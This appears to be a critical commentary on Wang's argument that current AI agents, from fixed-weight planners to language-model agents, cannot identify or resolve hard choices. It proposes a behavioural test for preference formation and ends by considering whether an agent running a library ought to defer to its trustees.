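Wang argues that current AI agents can neither identify hard choices nor resolve them. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress and takes the path with the best total. Two paths may tie, but the software never classifies them as incomparable. Wang suggests that an agent could identify hard choices by containing several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer an option if every model scored it highest, and would count the choice as hard if the models ranked the options differently.

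This design applies the set model of a vague goal, and the choice of weights matters. If the models for the library gave loans between 40 and 60 percent of the weight, they would differ in how they rank A and B. But they would all rank C first, as the vague charter would with the same range of weights, so choosing among the three would not be hard.

Resolving a hard choice is a further step, which Wang defines as moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new. An agent that switched off all but one of its reward models would end up with a preference, but Wang does not count this as resolution. Sharpening amounts to the same thing here, so an AI agent that sharpened its own goal would only have picked an option, without resolving the choice. Wang treats it as fact, on the basis of expert opinion, that no known technology lets AI agents revise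 their objectives as people revise their desires. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within frameworks that people designed for people's purposes. Wang maintains this position in the version presented at a 2026 conference.

The claim is convincing for a planner with fixed weights but less so for agents built on language models, which now include the most capable agents. Wang sets these aside because they predict text and play the part of a decision-maker without weighing objectives of their own, while granting that some of them act directly. But such an agent can set out the considerations for two options, settle on one and carry it out. It then appears to have resolved the choice, though its deliberation may only have brought out a preference that training had already fixed. We can't determine which happened from these agents' rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers,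 because hard choices have no such answers.

A better test would offer the agent slightly improved options before and after it deliberates. Suppose small improvements to either option made no difference beforehand, but afterwards the agent kept to one option even when the other became slightly better. That would be evidence that it had formed a preference. Wang reasonably doubts that behaviour alone can distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, but we rely on much the same evidence about other people. Human design of the agent's framework seems to bear more on whether its commitments are its own than on whether it can form a preference. So Wang's denial is too sweeping as a claim about all present agents, although an agent's written reasoning does not refute it.

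Whether AI agents should resolve such choices is a separate question. Chang would have the machine stop and wait for a human. Wang replies that a car in traffic cannot do this, but also warns that an agent able to revise its objectives could drift from ours. If an AI agent ran the library and its goal didn't settle whether to favor loans or study, it would, unlike the car, have time to ask the trustees, who have the authority to sharpen the goal and can take a month to answer.
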